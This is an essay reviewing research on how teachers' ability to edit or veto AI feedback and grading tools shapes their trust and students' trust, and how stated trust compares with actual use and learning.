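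Some students would also trust an AI more than their teacher. A few of Han and colleagues' participants hoped that AI could act as an "unbiased third party" and stop teachers from having favourites. A student who thinks her teacher dislikes her would trust the feedback less if that teacher could veto the AI. The German teachers whom Nagashima and colleagues interviewed feared that students would find the AI's decisions fairer than the teachers' own, although the students said that they trusted their teachers more.

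Students seem to care most about a human decision when the result counts. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some students were content with an automatic grader for practice but wanted a person to verify real grades. Staff on their course already did this for exams, so the students may have been partly describing what they were used to.

### Do teachers trust AI more when they can change it?

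Teachers say that being able to change the output matters to them. In *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (2026), schoolteachers tried a tool that drafts marking criteria, then compared their own grading of a sample assignment with the tool's. Many became more open to using it, mainly when they could imagine the AI writing drafts while they made the final decisions. The exercise also helped them say what they would and wouldn't trust the tool to do, which is closer to well-placed trust than general enthusiasm. But no group tried a version they couldn't change, so some of the new openness may have come from practice.

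A well-known experiment by the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues tested the effect of control on trust, though not with teachers. People predicted students' test scores and could choose to rely on a statistical model that made mistakes. They chose the model much more often if they could adjust its predictions, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. The model usually predicted better than they did, so their extra trust was well placed. But the result also suggests that even a token edit button could make teachers more willing to use an AI feedback tool, whether or not its drafts are good.

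Teachers need more than the ability to edit a draft to judge it. Farooq and colleagues interviewed 13 teachers about which tasks they would hand to AI. Nine would accept drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none would let AI draft the learning objectives. Those who would accept AI marking wanted to give the AI a rubric first. The researchers conclude that teachers hand over work when a standard outside the AI, such as a textbook or a rubric, defines a correct result and they can check the output against it. Checking also takes time and subject knowledge, and private schools gave teachers more support for it than government schools did.

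Some teachers rejected AI even when they could check its work. Several government-school teachers refused to let it mark quizzes that had answer keys, because they thought students looked for evidence of the teacher's own effort. Eleven of the 13 teachers did not use AI to encourage or comfort students. This fits the students' ratings, which fell most on sincerity. The interviews recorded what teachers said they would do, but no one observed whether they did it.

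*AI as a Teaching Partner* reports that when an AI grader's scores drifted or it took off points for reasons outside the rubric, even teachers who were open to AI could quickly lose trust in it. Losing trust in a faulty tool is reasonable, but it requires teachers to notice the fault. *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (2025) describes work on calibrating university instructors' trust as sparse and says that most related efforts have been for students.

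### What students say and what they do

Many students use AI feedback even though they trust it less than teachers' feedback. *GenAI vs teachers* (Buckingham Shum and Girdler, 2025) reports that half of 6,960 students surveyed at several universities had asked generative AI for feedback. FE News' *AI or Teacher Feedback* reports that 90.5% found teachers' feedback trustworthy, compared with 60.1% for AI feedback.

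*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports that the eight students it studied trusted human experts but seldom turned to them, because they feared judgement or felt anxious about asking. They trusted AI less but relied on it more, because it was always available and they could use it without anyone knowing. If that pattern is common, involving a teacher could make students trust AI feedback more but ask for it less.

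In experiments, too, people's ratings of feedback don't always match how they act on it. In *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, 282 US college students read the same message, labelled as coming from either an instructor or an AI. Those with the instructor label found it more useful and easier to act on, apparently because they thought someone had invested effort in them, but they didn't engage significantly more with the revision task. Morris and Maes found that people rated feedback about equally helpful whatever the label, but those who believed the assistant was human worked for longer. A school that wants to know whether students trust its AI feedback should therefore ask them and also look at what they do with good and bad comments.

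### Does more trust lead to more learning?

None of the studies here shows that human control leads students or teachers to trust AI feedback. Vu and colleagues cite a 2021 review by van der Kleij and Lipnevich, which found only limited and inconsistent evidence linking students' perceptions of feedback to their use of it or to their learning. They also cite an older experiment in which students received detailed comments on their essays. Researchers told some students that the comments came from an instructor and told others that the comments came from a computer. The stated source had little effect on how well the students did.

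In *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2025), students on a Java programming course received feedback from their instructor and GPT-4 without knowing who had written which. They found the instructor's feedback more useful and improved their work more after receiving it. Trust in the instructor can't explain the difference, because the students didn't know which feedback was the instructor's. The instructor's comments were probably better for that task, and an AI with more information about the course might have done as well.

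To test whether well-placed trust helps students learn, researchers could mix a few deliberately wrong comments into the feedback, record which comments each student followed, and test the students without AI some weeks later. Students who followed the good comments and rejected the wrong ones should do better than those who just followed more comments. But following a good comment doesn't guarantee learning. In the FeedbackWriter trial, better second drafts didn't lead to better test scores.
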